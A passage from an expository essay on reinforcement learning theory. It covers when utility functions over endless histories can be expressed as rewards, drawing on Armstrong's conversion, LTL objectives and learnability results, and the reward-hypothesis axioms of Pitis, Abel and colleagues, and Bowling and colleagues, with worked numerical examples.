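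However, the outcome depends on the reference policy. With "always a" as the reference, the expected utility is 1 as long as the agent has never chosen b, and 0 afterwards. If we leave out the constant in the first step, the reward is 0 for every a, and the first b, at step m, brings a penalty of γ^−(m−1). Later choices of b bring no penalty. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is about 2.6 at step 10 and 175 at step 50. Discounting reduces each of these penalties to 1, so a history returns −1 if it contains a b and 0 otherwise. This return is the utility minus 1, so these rewards rank all policies correctly. Armstrong's condition is therefore sufficient for a conversion but not necessary.

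The penalties grow without limit, as they must for this utility function. Suppose a bounded reward function, with rewards between −l and l, ranked all policies as the utility does. The policies "a for n steps, then b forever", for n = 0, 1, 2, ..., all have a utility of 0, so they would all need the same return. Each shares its first n steps with "always a", so its return differs from that of "always a" by at most 2l·γ^n/(1 − γ). This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so "always a" would need the same return as the others, although its utility is higher.

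In this example, a bounded reward of 1 for each a still correctly makes "always a" the unique best policy. But it ranks an agent that switches permanently from a to b at step 50 above one that does so at step 2, although both have a utility of 0.

### A utility function that no reward matches

The next utility function cannot be represented even with unbounded rewards. It gives 1 to every history in which the agent chooses action a infinitely often, and 0 to every other history.

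No finite history determines which of the two will happen. The reference policies "always a" and "always b" therefore make v_m constant, and all rewards after the first are 0. A more promising reference policy is to repeat the last action forever. Then v_m is 1 after each a and 0 after each b. The discounted rewards correctly add up to 1 for a history that ends in an endless run of a, and to 0 for one that ends in an endless run of b. But for a, b, a, b, … the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges, although the utility is 1.

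Every other reward function fails in a similar way, even if each reward can depend on the whole history. Suppose some reward function gave every endless history a return and ranked all policies as the utility does. All histories with infinitely many a's would have the same return, G₁, and all the others would have the same lower return, G₀. Let c be their midpoint. We can now construct a history that contradicts this supposition.

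1. Choose a again and again. If this went on forever, the running total of discounted rewards would approach G₁, so at some point it must rise above c. Stop there.
2. Now choose b again and again. If this went on forever, the history would contain only finitely many a's and the running total would approach G₀. At some point it must therefore fall below c. Stop there.
3. Go back to the first step, and repeat the two steps forever.

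Each round after the first includes at least one a, because the total starts below c and has to rise above it. In the first round, we choose a at least once. The resulting history therefore contains infinitely many a's, and its return should be G₁. But its running total falls below c in every round, so it can't approach G₁.

The proof assumes that a return is the limit of the running total of rewards. It doesn't rule out other ways of scoring a stream of rewards, such as the long-run average.

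### Which utility functions have matching rewards

We can derive a general classification from these arguments, though it is not a theorem in Armstrong's post. Here, a reward function matches a utility function if every endless history has a return equal to its utility. The discount factor is fixed, and the reward may depend on the whole history.

**Bounded rewards** match exactly those utility functions whose dependence on the steps after k shrinks at least as fast as γ^k. If two histories share their first k steps, bounded rewards can make their returns differ by at most 2l·γ^k/(1 − γ), so a matching utility function must have this property. Conversely, suppose the utilities of two such histories never differ by more than C·γ^k, for some number C. Pick one way to continue each unfinished history, and let v_k be the utility of the history completed in that way. The completed histories behind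 v_k and v_(k−1) share their first k − 1 steps, so the two utilities differ by at most C·γ^(k−1). Dividing by γ^(k−1) gives a reward of at most C. (The first reward is v₁, which is also bounded.)

**Unbounded rewards** can match a utility function if and only if it is the limit, for every history, of functions of finite histories. The condition is necessary because the return is the limit of the running total, which after k steps depends only on those steps. It is also sufficient. Suppose the utility of every history is the limit of u₁, u₂, u₃, …, where u_k depends only on the first k steps. With u₀ = 0, the rewards γ^−(k−1) × (u_k − u_(k−1)) make the running total after k steps equal to u_k, so the return equals the utility. If the utility function is bounded, the designer can cut off every u_k at the same bounds. The expected totals then approach the expected utility, so expected return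 puts policies in the same order as expected utility.

The utility functions that meet Armstrong's condition for all environments lie between these two classes. Any reference policy produces a matching reward for each of them, but that reward may be unbounded.

| Utility of an endless history | Matching rewards with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.8^i for each a at step i | Bounded |
| 1/i² for each a at step i | Unbounded, from any reference policy |
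| 1 if the agent never chooses b | Unbounded, from a suitable reference policy |
| 1 if the agent chooses b exactly once | Unbounded, from a suitable reference policy |
| 1 if the agent chooses a infinitely often | None |

Armstrong uses a utility function like the one in the first row to show that a bounded utility can require an unbounded reward, but he reverses one inequality. Suppose each a at step i adds β^i to the utility, and the reference policy is "always b". The reward for choosing a at step i is then β^i/γ^(i−1). Armstrong writes in the post that this grows without limit if β is smaller than γ, but it grows only if β is larger. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.8, the reward starts at 0.8 and shrinks. With β = 0.95, it reaches about 13 at step 50 and 200 at step 100.

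A designer who can choose the discount factor could solve this by raising γ to 0.95. Raising γ can't fix Armstrong's other example, which uses 1/i² in place of β^i, because 1/i² eventually shrinks more slowly than γ^i for every γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, the reward for a is 0.07 at step 50, 3.4 at step 100 and about 32,000 at step 200, even though the total utility never exceeds 1.65.

The factor γ^−(m−1) in the unbounded rewards exactly cancels the discounting. A reward function therefore exists, but it is hard to use for training, because an agent would have to learn from rare rewards thousands or millions of times larger than the others.

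### When a best policy exists

A designer can also give the agent the utility function directly, without rewards. Wyeth and Hutter do this for AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable environment. They replace its discounted sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. A utility function is continuous if, as more of a history becomes fixed, the highest and lowest utilities still possible both approach the utility of the complete history. If the agent has finitely many actions and observations, continuity also gives a single limit f(m) for all histories, so continuous utility functions satisfy Armstrong's condition.

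Wyeth and Hutter need continuity to guarantee a best policy. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take an endless series of policies whose expected utilities approach the highest possible level.
2. There are finitely many first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share one. Keep only those. Among them, infinitely many also make the same choices after every one-step history. Keep only those, and continue in this way.
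3. The choices that remain define a new policy. For any number of steps, it agrees over those steps with policies as close to the highest level as we like.
4. By continuity, the steps after that hardly affect the utility. The new policy therefore reaches the highest level itself.

Their example without a best policy works like Mennen's button, where a first press at step n is worth 1 − 1/n. From the policies "press at step n", whose values approach 1, this procedure constructs "never press", which is worth 0. The fourth step therefore fails, because the utility function isn't continuous. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy would be to press at step 4, for a discounted value of 0.547.

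Whether a utility function has a matching reward does not determine whether it has a best policy. The button has no best policy, even though a reward of γ^−(n−1) × (1 − 1/n) for the first press at step n matches its utility. For the utility of choosing a infinitely often, "always a" is a best policy, but no reward matches. This example is a favourable case because the agent can simply choose a every time. Wyeth and Hutter remark that best policies for bringing about events that depend only on the endless future are commonly undefined.

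They also consider histories that may stop. Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses eventually produce no more output, and no algorithm can identify them all beforehand. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. If there are two possible observations and AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, 0.2 is missing.

One reading is that the agent has a 20% chance of dying, in which case the designer must also assign utilities to finite histories. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to death. They propose treating it instead as ignorance, meaning that the missing 0.2 could belong to any continuation. The agent then considers every way of assigning it and judges each policy by the worst case.

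If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case after a stop is a reward of 0 forever, so a policy has the same value whether a stop means death or ignorance. Otherwise the two readings can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history first. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^−t. If a stop means death, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1 and always choosing action 2 has a value of only 2/3. If a stop means ignorance, the worst case is a reward of 1 at that step and every later one, because 1 is the lowest possible reward. This raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3, which makes it the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify judging by the worst case.

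### Long-run goals in temporal logic

Engineers often have goals like those in the last three rows of the table. They can write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language from software verification with operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, translate three standard control tasks:

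- balancing a pole on a cart: the pole is always up;
- driving a weak car up a hill: the car eventually reaches the goal;
- swinging up a pendulum: the pendulum is eventually always up.

A history satisfies "eventually always a" if a holds at every step after some finite point (*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, 2026). Such a goal is a utility function equal to 1 for histories that satisfy it and 0 for the rest, so a policy's expected utility is its probability of success.

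Under the classification above, a goal has a matching bounded reward if the first few steps decide whether it is met. "Always" and "eventually" goals require unbounded rewards. "Eventually always a" has no matching reward, because it is the negation of "not-a infinitely often".

A designer who only wants the best policy doesn't need a matching reward. But the designer usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, so the reward has to make the right policy optimal whatever they are. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no bounded, discounted reward does this for the goal of eventually reaching a certain state, even if the reward depends on the whole history.

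Suppose a robot can take a shortcut, which brings it to its destination in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise destroys it. Or it can walk to a gate in one step and wait there. The gate lets it through to the destination with probability q at each later step, so it arrives eventually with probability 1. Waiting is therefore the better policy. Now let the reward be 1 on arrival:

| Policy | Chance of arriving | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return with γ = 0.999 |
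|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gate with q = 0.01 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.909 |
| Gate with q = 0.001 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.5 |

A discount factor γ of 0.999 is high enough for the first gate but not for the second. In general, γ has to exceed 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1q), which the designer can't calculate without knowing q.

The proof by Alur and colleagues also covers other bounded rewards. To match the robot's goal, such a reward must give certain arrival at the destination a return that is higher by some margin than that of an endless wait. Because of discounting, the rewards after some step t are too small to make up that margin. If the gate is so slow that the robot will almost certainly still be waiting at step t, choosing the gate has almost the same return as waiting forever. The shortcut then has the higher return, even if it is slightly less likely to succeed.

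This result does not apply to the unbounded reward γ^−(m−1) for arriving at step m, because that reward gives 1 for the gate and 0.9 for the shortcut whatever q is. A more practical alternative is to judge policies by their long-run average reward per step. If the robot gets 1 for every step after it arrives, the average is 1 for the gate and 0.9 for the shortcut, exactly the chances of arriving. Alur and colleagues showed that this works for every goal of eventually reaching or always avoiding something. But a long-run average is unaffected by any finite delay, so arriving after one step is no better than arriving after a million.

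Goals that require something to happen infinitely often also cause problems for average reward. A robot that returns to its charger once every million steps, forever, satisfies "visit the charger infinitely often", but its average reward can be almost the same as if it never returned. Alur and colleagues used such rare visits to show that no single reward machine (a reward function with a finite memory) is right for this goal in every environment if its only input is whether the robot is at the charger. They left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could work.

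*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can, for all LTL goals and for the broader class of ω-regular goals (those that a finite automaton can check on an endless history). The machine records the observed transitions. When these show that the agent has reached a group of states where it could satisfy the goal forever, the machine designates one suitable action in each of those states. It then gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent takes the designated actions. If the agent takes a different action, the rewards stop unless the agent later discovers new transitions.

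Any policy that maximises the average reward from this machine also maximises the chance of satisfying the goal, but the reverse doesn't hold. If the machine designates a at every step, an agent that alternates between a and b still chooses a infinitely often, but its average reward is 0. The machine's reward therefore identifies a best policy without ranking all policies correctly, which is consistent with the impossibility proof for "infinitely often". The machine also needs memory, because without it even "visit the petrol station exactly once" has no suitable average reward.

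### What an agent can learn from samples

Even with a suitable reward, an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn from experience. For bounded, discounted rewards, some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that with high probability they find a nearly optimal policy within a number of samples that the designer can calculate in advance, without knowing the transition probabilities.

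Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that an LTL goal allows this guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps always decides whether a history satisfies it. To see why "eventually reach h" doesn't qualify, suppose a state has two actions. One leads to h with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The agent doesn't know which action is which, and it learns nothing until it leaves the state. If p is 0.00001, the chance of leaving within 1,000 tries is about 1%. However many tries the designer allows, p could be so small that the agent probably has to guess.

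Alur and colleagues independently proved a related result for goals of the form "always avoid this". They trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness: a tiny error in the transition probabilities can completely change how good a policy is. For example, a machine that never fails runs forever with probability 1, but if it has a one-in-a-million chance of failing permanently at each step, that probability drops to 0. With a reward of 1 per working step and γ = 0.9, the two returns are nearly equal, at 10 and 9.9999.

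Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) showed in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that continuity is enough for a PAC guarantee, at least if the algorithm can look up the exact utility of any history. They call a utility function continuous if, for any margin of error, there is a number of steps H such that any two histories with the same first H steps have utilities within that margin of each other. The algorithm can then ignore everything after the first H steps and solve a problem with a last step.

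For rewards between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, H = 66 is enough. For the utility function that adds 1/i² for each a, H = 100 is enough. No bounded reward matches this function for any discount factor, but an agent can still learn it with a guarantee, so needing unbounded rewards doesn't by itself make a goal unlearnable in this sense. Yang and colleagues also show that continuity isn't strictly necessary.

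For goals without a PAC guarantee, an algorithm can still converge to a best policy if it runs forever. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves this by solving a series of discounted problems with γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, …, with increasing accuracy. In every finite environment, once k is large enough, the best policies for the discounted problem are also best for the original goal. In the robot example, this happens after k = 901 if q is 0.01 and after k = 9,001 if q is 0.001. The designer doesn't know q, so they can't tell when to stop.

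*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses no rewards and works in stages, directly with the chance of reaching the goal. At stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 2^−k, and collects enough samples to find a policy within 2^−k of the best. If the assumption is true, the chance of error is at most 2^−k.

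For the robot with q = 0.01, the assumption is true from stage 7 on, because 2^−7 is about 0.008. The two policies differ by 0.1 in their chance of success, so a policy within 0.008 of the best must be the best one. The chances of error at all later stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 the algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes and produces only optimal policies from some stage on. Palasamudram and colleagues report that such policies appeared quickly on standard test problems. The result extends to all LTL goals, because finding the best policy for any of them can be reduced to reaching certain states. But the stage from which the policies are optimal again depends on probabilities the designer doesn't know.

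### Workarounds in practice

Practitioners often change the goal so that there is a last step. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this for several agents learning at once. It turns each goal into an automaton that reads a finite run and gives a reward at the end, which makes the expected reward equal to the chance of success. If all runs have the same length, discounting reduces every final reward by the same factor, so the best policy doesn't change. If runs can end early, discounting makes early success worth more, which can again favour a risky shortcut.

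Alur and colleagues describe another approach, which turns "infinitely often" into "eventually". After each visit to the desired state, the run ends successfully with a small probability, so an agent that keeps visiting forever is certain to succeed eventually. But an agent can also succeed without meeting the original goal. If the probability is 1%, an agent that visits the state 100 times and then never returns succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. The designer can reduce this error by making the probability smaller, but how small it has to be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

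Some designers apply the discount factor only at steps with a positive reward, so that waiting doesn't reduce the return. For the robot, this makes the return equal to the chance of arriving, which is 1 for the gate and 0.9 for the shortcut. For goals that require repeated visits, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* notes that such methods generally preserve the best policy only with a suitable discount factor, which the designer can't choose without knowing the transition probabilities. Other designers assume they know something about the environment, such as its smallest transition probability, or accept a confidence interval that may be too wide to be useful.

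Many systems restrict the language in which people can state goals. SpectRL, for example, allows only combinations of tasks in which the agent must reach one set of states while staying within another. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) convert such a goal into more frequent rewards. If the agent still fails too often, their program, AutoSpec, finds where the attempts went wrong and tightens the goal.

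In one of their examples, an agent has to cross nine rooms by way of a middle region, but part of that region is a trap it can't escape. AutoSpec removes the trap from the region the agent is supposed to reach. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every history that satisfies the tightened goal also satisfies the original one, so an agent that learns to achieve the new goal also achieves the old one. The two utility functions can still rank policies differently, because the original gives 1 to some histories that don't satisfy the new goal.

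## 2019 to 2023: which preferences a step-by-step reward can express

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives, called its reward. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that this definition and Sutton's hypothesis together imply that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

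Armstrong's conversion seems to support the hypothesis, at least for goals that a finite history settles. But the rewards it produces can depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. Between 2019 and 2023, several papers worked out which preferences a Markov reward can express.

### Why one discount factor isn't enough

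Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that walks forever along the side of a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

Suppose a designer tries to represent these utilities with one reward for each kind of step and a discount factor of 0.9. (The utilities of the routes with jumps are illustrative.)

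| Route | Utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path, jump down after one step | 70 | 70 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| High path, jump down twice after one step | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |

A step along the middle path turns a route worth 80 into one worth 70, so its reward must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Staying on that path forever then returns −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. Similarly, the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and staying there forever returns −30. Both values are wrong, and so is their order. No other discount factor γ fixes the order, because the two values are 80 − 10/(1 − γ) for the middle path and 70 − 10/(1 − γ) for the high path, which is always 10 lower.

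The conflict disappears if each path can have its own discount factor. For example, each step on the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, and each step on the high path a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5. Walking one step on the high path before jumping is then worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying on it forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, as required.

Pitis argues that nothing about such utilities is irrational, and derives the more general form of discounting from seven axioms. The first four are close relatives of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to lotteries over pairs of a starting state and a policy. The other three concern time:

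- The agent is indifferent between two policies that lead to exactly the same behaviour from its starting state.
- It ranks its plans for the time after an action in the same way before and after taking that action.
- It is mildly impatient, so that what happens very late matters less and less.

These axioms allow a discount factor that depends on the state and action. It can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

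A fixed discount factor can still give the best policy. Pitis proves that, for a given fixed γ, there is always exactly one reward function whose optimal values equal the true utilities of the best policy. In the cliff example, this is the reward function behind the table's last column. Its values are wrong only for routes the agent shouldn't take. The best routes have their correct values of 100, 80 and 70, and the agent jumps down at once.

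### Preferences that ignore the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from preferences over lotteries of finite histories and add one axiom, memorylessness. It requires that the steps already taken never change how the agent ranks what can follow. If τ is a history that ends in some state, and L and M are lotteries that start in that state, then τ followed by L is at least as good as τ followed by M if and only if L is at least as good as M.

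People often violate this. Bowling and colleagues mention someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, once the 100 days have passed, takes the $100 instead of waiting another day for the $110. Adding a 100-day wait before both options reverses the preference.

For preferences that do satisfy the axiom, the proof shows where rewards come from:

1. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the preferences have a utility function u. Set the utility of the empty history to 0.
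2. Take a step t and put it in front of every lottery that can follow it. The utilities of these longer lotteries give a second utility function for the original ones.
3. By memorylessness, the two functions rank all these lotteries alike. They can therefore differ only by a positive factor and an added constant.
4. Call the constant r(t) and the factor m(t). Then u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), where t·τ means step t followed by history τ.

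The constant r(t) is a Markov reward, and the multiplier m(t) is a discount factor that is specific to each step and may exceed 1. The designer must specify only these two numbers for each possible step, instead of a utility for every possible history.

A plain sum of rewards needs a stronger axiom. Suppose step a has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1, while step b has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. Either can be followed by c, worth 10, or d, worth 9. Alone, a is better than b, and c is better than d. But a followed by c is worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, which is less than b followed by d, worth 1 + 1 × 9 = 10. The axiom of additivity, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh state in terms of mixtures of lotteries, rules out such cases. It requires the strength of a preference, not just its direction, to be the same whatever came before, so every multiplier has to be 1.

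If the agent cares only about the states where a history starts and ends, the utility simplifies further to the difference between the potentials of those two states. The reward for such a goal consists entirely of potential-based shaping terms (with γ = 1).

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also note that a goal is always easy to express if the designer wants one particular policy. The reward can be +1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. Difficulties arise when a goal concerns more than one policy.

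### Sets of acceptable policies

In a paper of 2021, Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, whom she can direct only through a Markov reward. Her task can take one of three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be better than the rest;
- a partial ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs uncompared;
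- a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length, for example "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least a subgoal in under twenty".

They prove that for each of the three forms there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. For instance, suppose a kitchen robot serves fish or meat at lunch and again at dinner, and its owner wants two different dishes in either order. The robot's state records which meal is due but not what it served before.

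Here a Markov reward is four numbers, one for each dish at each meal. Suppose fish gives 3 at lunch and 2 at dinner, and meat gives 1 at lunch and 4 at dinner.

| Lunch, dinner | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fish, meat | Yes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Meat, fish | Yes | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Fish, fish | No | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Meat, meat | No | 1 + 4 = 5 |

The two acceptable policies have a combined total of 10, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two totals are equal whatever the four numbers are, because each pair of policies collects each number exactly once. No choice of numbers can therefore make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones, since their combined total would have to be higher. Discounting multiplies the dinner rewards by γ for both pairs, so the totals stay equal. The same proof works in any two-state environment where the agent's actions don't affect which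 states it visits.

Abel and colleagues base their argument on optimal policies. If "fish, meat" and "meat, fish" are both optimal, then both dishes are optimal at both meals, so all four policies are optimal. If an owner objects only to meat at both meals, a reward can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable one. A reward of 1 for fish and 0 for meat gives the three acceptable policies values of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one 0. But no reward can give all three the same value and the fourth a lower one. Abel and colleagues therefore distinguish between requiring all acceptable policies to have the same value and requiring only that each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

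Their second counterexample involves a state that the agent never reaches. One action in the left-hand state keeps the agent there. Alice accepts only the policy that takes this action on the left and would take the first action on the right. No reward can make this policy better than one that also stays on the left but would take the second action on the right, because the agent never reaches the right-hand state under either policy.

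Not every environment has inexpressible tasks. With one state and two actions, for example, a Markov reward can express any set of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues therefore give algorithms that decide whether a particular task is expressible in a particular, known environment, and construct a reward if it is. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the unknown rewards.
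2. Do the same for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. These near neighbours are enough because a policy that no single change of action can improve is already optimal.
3. Look for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value and make this value exceed every fringe policy's by as large a margin as possible. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.
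4. If the largest possible margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

The algorithms for the other two forms of task also use linear programs. They run in a manageable time only if the rewards can be any numbers. When Alice may use only a few different values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method and there probably isn't one. The algorithms can also find a single reward that works in several environments, if there is one. But sometimes a task can be expressed in each of two environments and no single reward works in both, so Alice has to know where Bob will act.

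To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, usually with four states and three actions, and ran the algorithm on each set. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, which is consistent with the fish and meat example. Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose, and random sets probably don't much resemble the tasks designers have in mind. Still, the experiment shows that failures also occur outside specially constructed examples.

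One experiment tested a constructed reward in training. The agent had to cross a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, and slipped sideways with probability 0.35. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. In squares next to the fire, the agent took the safe sideways move and relied on slips to make progress. In results averaged over 50 runs, an agent using Q-learning with the constructed reward quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The experiment is more a check on the algorithm that constructs the reward than evidence that such rewards are practical, because the designer had to know the acceptable policies in advance.

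### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues sought the exact conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold for it. They represent a goal as a preference between lotteries over finite histories. An agent prefers one policy to another if, from some number of steps on, it always prefers the lottery that the first policy produces. This definition covers discounted rewards, average rewards and tasks that end.

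Their new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, compares strengths of preference without mentioning utilities. For any step t and any two lotteries A and B, the agent has to be indifferent between these two mixtures:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

Here t·A means step t followed by A, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on t. In words, the agent's preference for A over B must be exactly γ(t) times as strong when t comes first. If γ(t) is 1, the mixtures are fair coin tosses and the agent doesn't mind which of the two lotteries the step delays.

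For example, suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and t has a reward of 1 and γ(t) = 0.5. Then t·A is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and t·B is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The first mixture is worth ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 4 = 5⅓, and the second is worth ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 10 = 5⅓.

By their theorem, preferences satisfy this axiom and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if they have a utility function of the form

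u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. The proof is short:

1. The first four axioms give a utility function. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone.
2. Apply the fifth axiom with A = h and B = the empty history. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the formula.
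3. Conversely, if the formula holds, u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every lottery A, so it is the same for A and B. Rearranging this equality gives the fifth axiom.

Applying the formula repeatedly gives a three-step history the value r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃, a discounted sum whose discount factor can vary. The fifth axiom amounts to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any non-negative number, and to additivity if γ(t) must always be 1. The theorem therefore includes both of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's results.

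The two counterexamples of Abel and colleagues fail for different reasons. The wish for two different dishes violates the fifth axiom. After a fish lunch, the owner prefers a meat dinner to a fish dinner. Since γ(t) can't be negative, meat must then be the better dinner on its own. After a meat lunch, the owner prefers fish, so by the same argument fish must be the better dinner, which is a contradiction.

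The case of the unreachable state satisfies the axioms but violates the assumption that preferences are about outcomes. The two policies produce identical histories, so someone who cares only about outcomes has to be indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that if the goal is itself a policy, the agent has little to work out and only has to carry it out. That seems right for most tasks, but someone can sensibly care about what an agent would do. A building's owner may want a guard who would raise the alarm in a fire, even if there is never a fire. A preference over outcomes is enough to explain this if there is some chance of a fire, but if there is none, the owner's preference is about the guard.

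Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat such assumptions as choices about what a reward means. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and they propose treating rewards as a notation for preferences between policies. Potential-based shaping then changes the form of the notation but keeps its meaning, much like rephrasing a sentence in the passive voice. On this view, Bowling and colleagues settled the reward hypothesis for one interpretation of the notation, and Abel and Ho suspect there are many others.

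### When a mixture isn't the average

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two policies. Its expected return is the average of the two policies' expected returns, even if the reward depends on the whole history. So if a goal ranks this mixture above both policies, or below two equally good ones, no reward can rank all policies as the goal does. Several common goals violate the independence axiom in this way.

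One example is a limit on an average, as when a designer wants a taxi to be as fast as possible while keeping its expected number of accidents below some level. Bowling and colleagues use an agent that chooses L or R twice and should maximise the expected total of a main reward r₁, while the expected total of a second reward r₂ must not be negative.

| History | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
|---|---|---|
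| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

A coin toss between RL and RR has an average r₁ of 0.5 and an average r₂ of 0, so it meets the limit. LL has an r₂ of −1 and doesn't, so the coin toss is better. The preference reverses if each option has only a 50% chance of happening, with RR otherwise. The option with the coin toss then averages 0.25 and 0.5, and the option with LL averages 0.5 and 0. Both meet the limit, so the option with LL is better because its r₁ is higher.

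The same limit violates continuity. Rank three options: the coin toss between RL and RR is best, a coin toss between LR and RR comes next, and LR alone is worst because it breaks the limit. Any mixture of the best and the worst that includes some chance of LR also breaks the limit, so none is exactly as good as the middle option. (The paper uses RR instead of LR as the worst option, but RR meets the limit.)

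A single reward can't even make the best policy here the only optimal one. That policy is to toss a coin between RR and one of the histories with an r₁ of 1. If the designer uses r₁ plus half of r₂ as the reward, LL, RL and RR all get 0.5. The coin toss is optimal, but so is always choosing LL, which breaks the limit.

Bowling and colleagues find such goals suspect. In the second comparison, LL is acceptable only because the agent might have ended up with RR instead. Once the agent knows that it won't get RR, the reason for accepting LL is gone. They consider independence easier to reject than the principle that what might have happened shouldn't affect what to do now. I think the objection has less force when one designer runs a thousand taxis, because both histories will then occur somewhere in the fleet. But then the outcome is what happens to the whole fleet, and a utility function can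 take the fleet's number of accidents into account.

Penalties for risk are another example. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between two actions, one giving 0 and the other giving 1. Its score is its expected total minus a penalty weight times the variance of the total.

| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score with weight 2 |
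|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2, equally likely | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between these policies | 1 (75%) or 2 (25%) | 1.25 | 0.1875 | 0.875 |

If the weight is above 2, the best policy is to choose the opposite, and the agent has to remember the first reward to follow this policy. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and say that adding to the state solves it. If the state records the first reward, the designer can express the best policy by giving a reward of 1 for the opposite action and 0 for the other.

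But even with memory, a reward can't express the whole ordering. When the weight is exactly 2, the first two policies are equally good and a coin toss between them is worse. Any reward that gives the two policies the same return also gives the coin toss that return, so it can't rank the coin toss lower.

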